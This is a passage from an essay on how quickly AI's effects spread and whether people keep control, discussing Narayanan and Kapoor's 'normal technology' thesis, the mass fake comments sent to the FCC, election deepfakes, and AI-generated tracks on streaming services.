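*AI is not normal technology*, a critique, raises a different objection, that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, even if it spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, so they could accept that the changes will be enormous. Human influence depends on whether people can still correct problems as the changes happen, and a slow loss of that ability would be hard to notice.

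Narayanan and Kapoor don't defend every barrier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a research organisation to study what holds AI's effects back. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, and they value delay when it gives people time to shape the technology. But they criticise resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They would ask how to test new drugs faster rather than simply accept that clinical trials take years.

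The evidence so far supports them on the speed of adoption. It is weaker on control, because a survey of how many firms use AI doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks it. If controlling AI becomes a large part of people's jobs, as they expect, how well that control works will depend heavily on how many decisions each person has to control. Competition gives employers a reason to keep raising that number, even in a country where AI spreads slowly.

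### Politics and culture

Democracies check voters' identities and give each eligible person one vote, so a thousand AI agents can't cast a thousand votes. Comments and letters to officials usually have no such protection. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent over 7 million of them with a simple program. AI can now make every letter different, which removes the easiest way to spot fakes. Elections have held up better than many people feared. *At a glance* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 study of 78 election deepfakes, which concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. But people can't use a vote every few years to tell a council which bus route to keep, so if officials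 stop trusting letters, people will lose much of their influence between elections. Officials could ask for an electronic ID with each comment, though this would silence some people who need to complain anonymously.

Culture has hardly any of these barriers. Nobody needs a licence to release a song or write a joke, listeners can switch in a second, and most platforms don't check whether the artist exists. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, although they accounted for only around 0.5% of listening. Listeners' choices still mattered a great deal, but software can also generate streams, and Deezer judged most streams of AI tracks to be fraudulent. Live performance keeps a physical barrier because audiences pay to see a person perform. Elsewhere, people would have to create the limits themselves.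 The economist Dani Rodrik (2026) argues in *The Five Stages of AI Grief* that AI's insight, imagination and humour undermine the assumption that creative work will remain exclusively human. Rodrik also worries that people lose understanding when they hand over intellectual work, and thinks they will need deliberate limits because the immediate benefits are so tempting. A publisher could accept only novels written by people, for instance, but would have to verify who wrote them.
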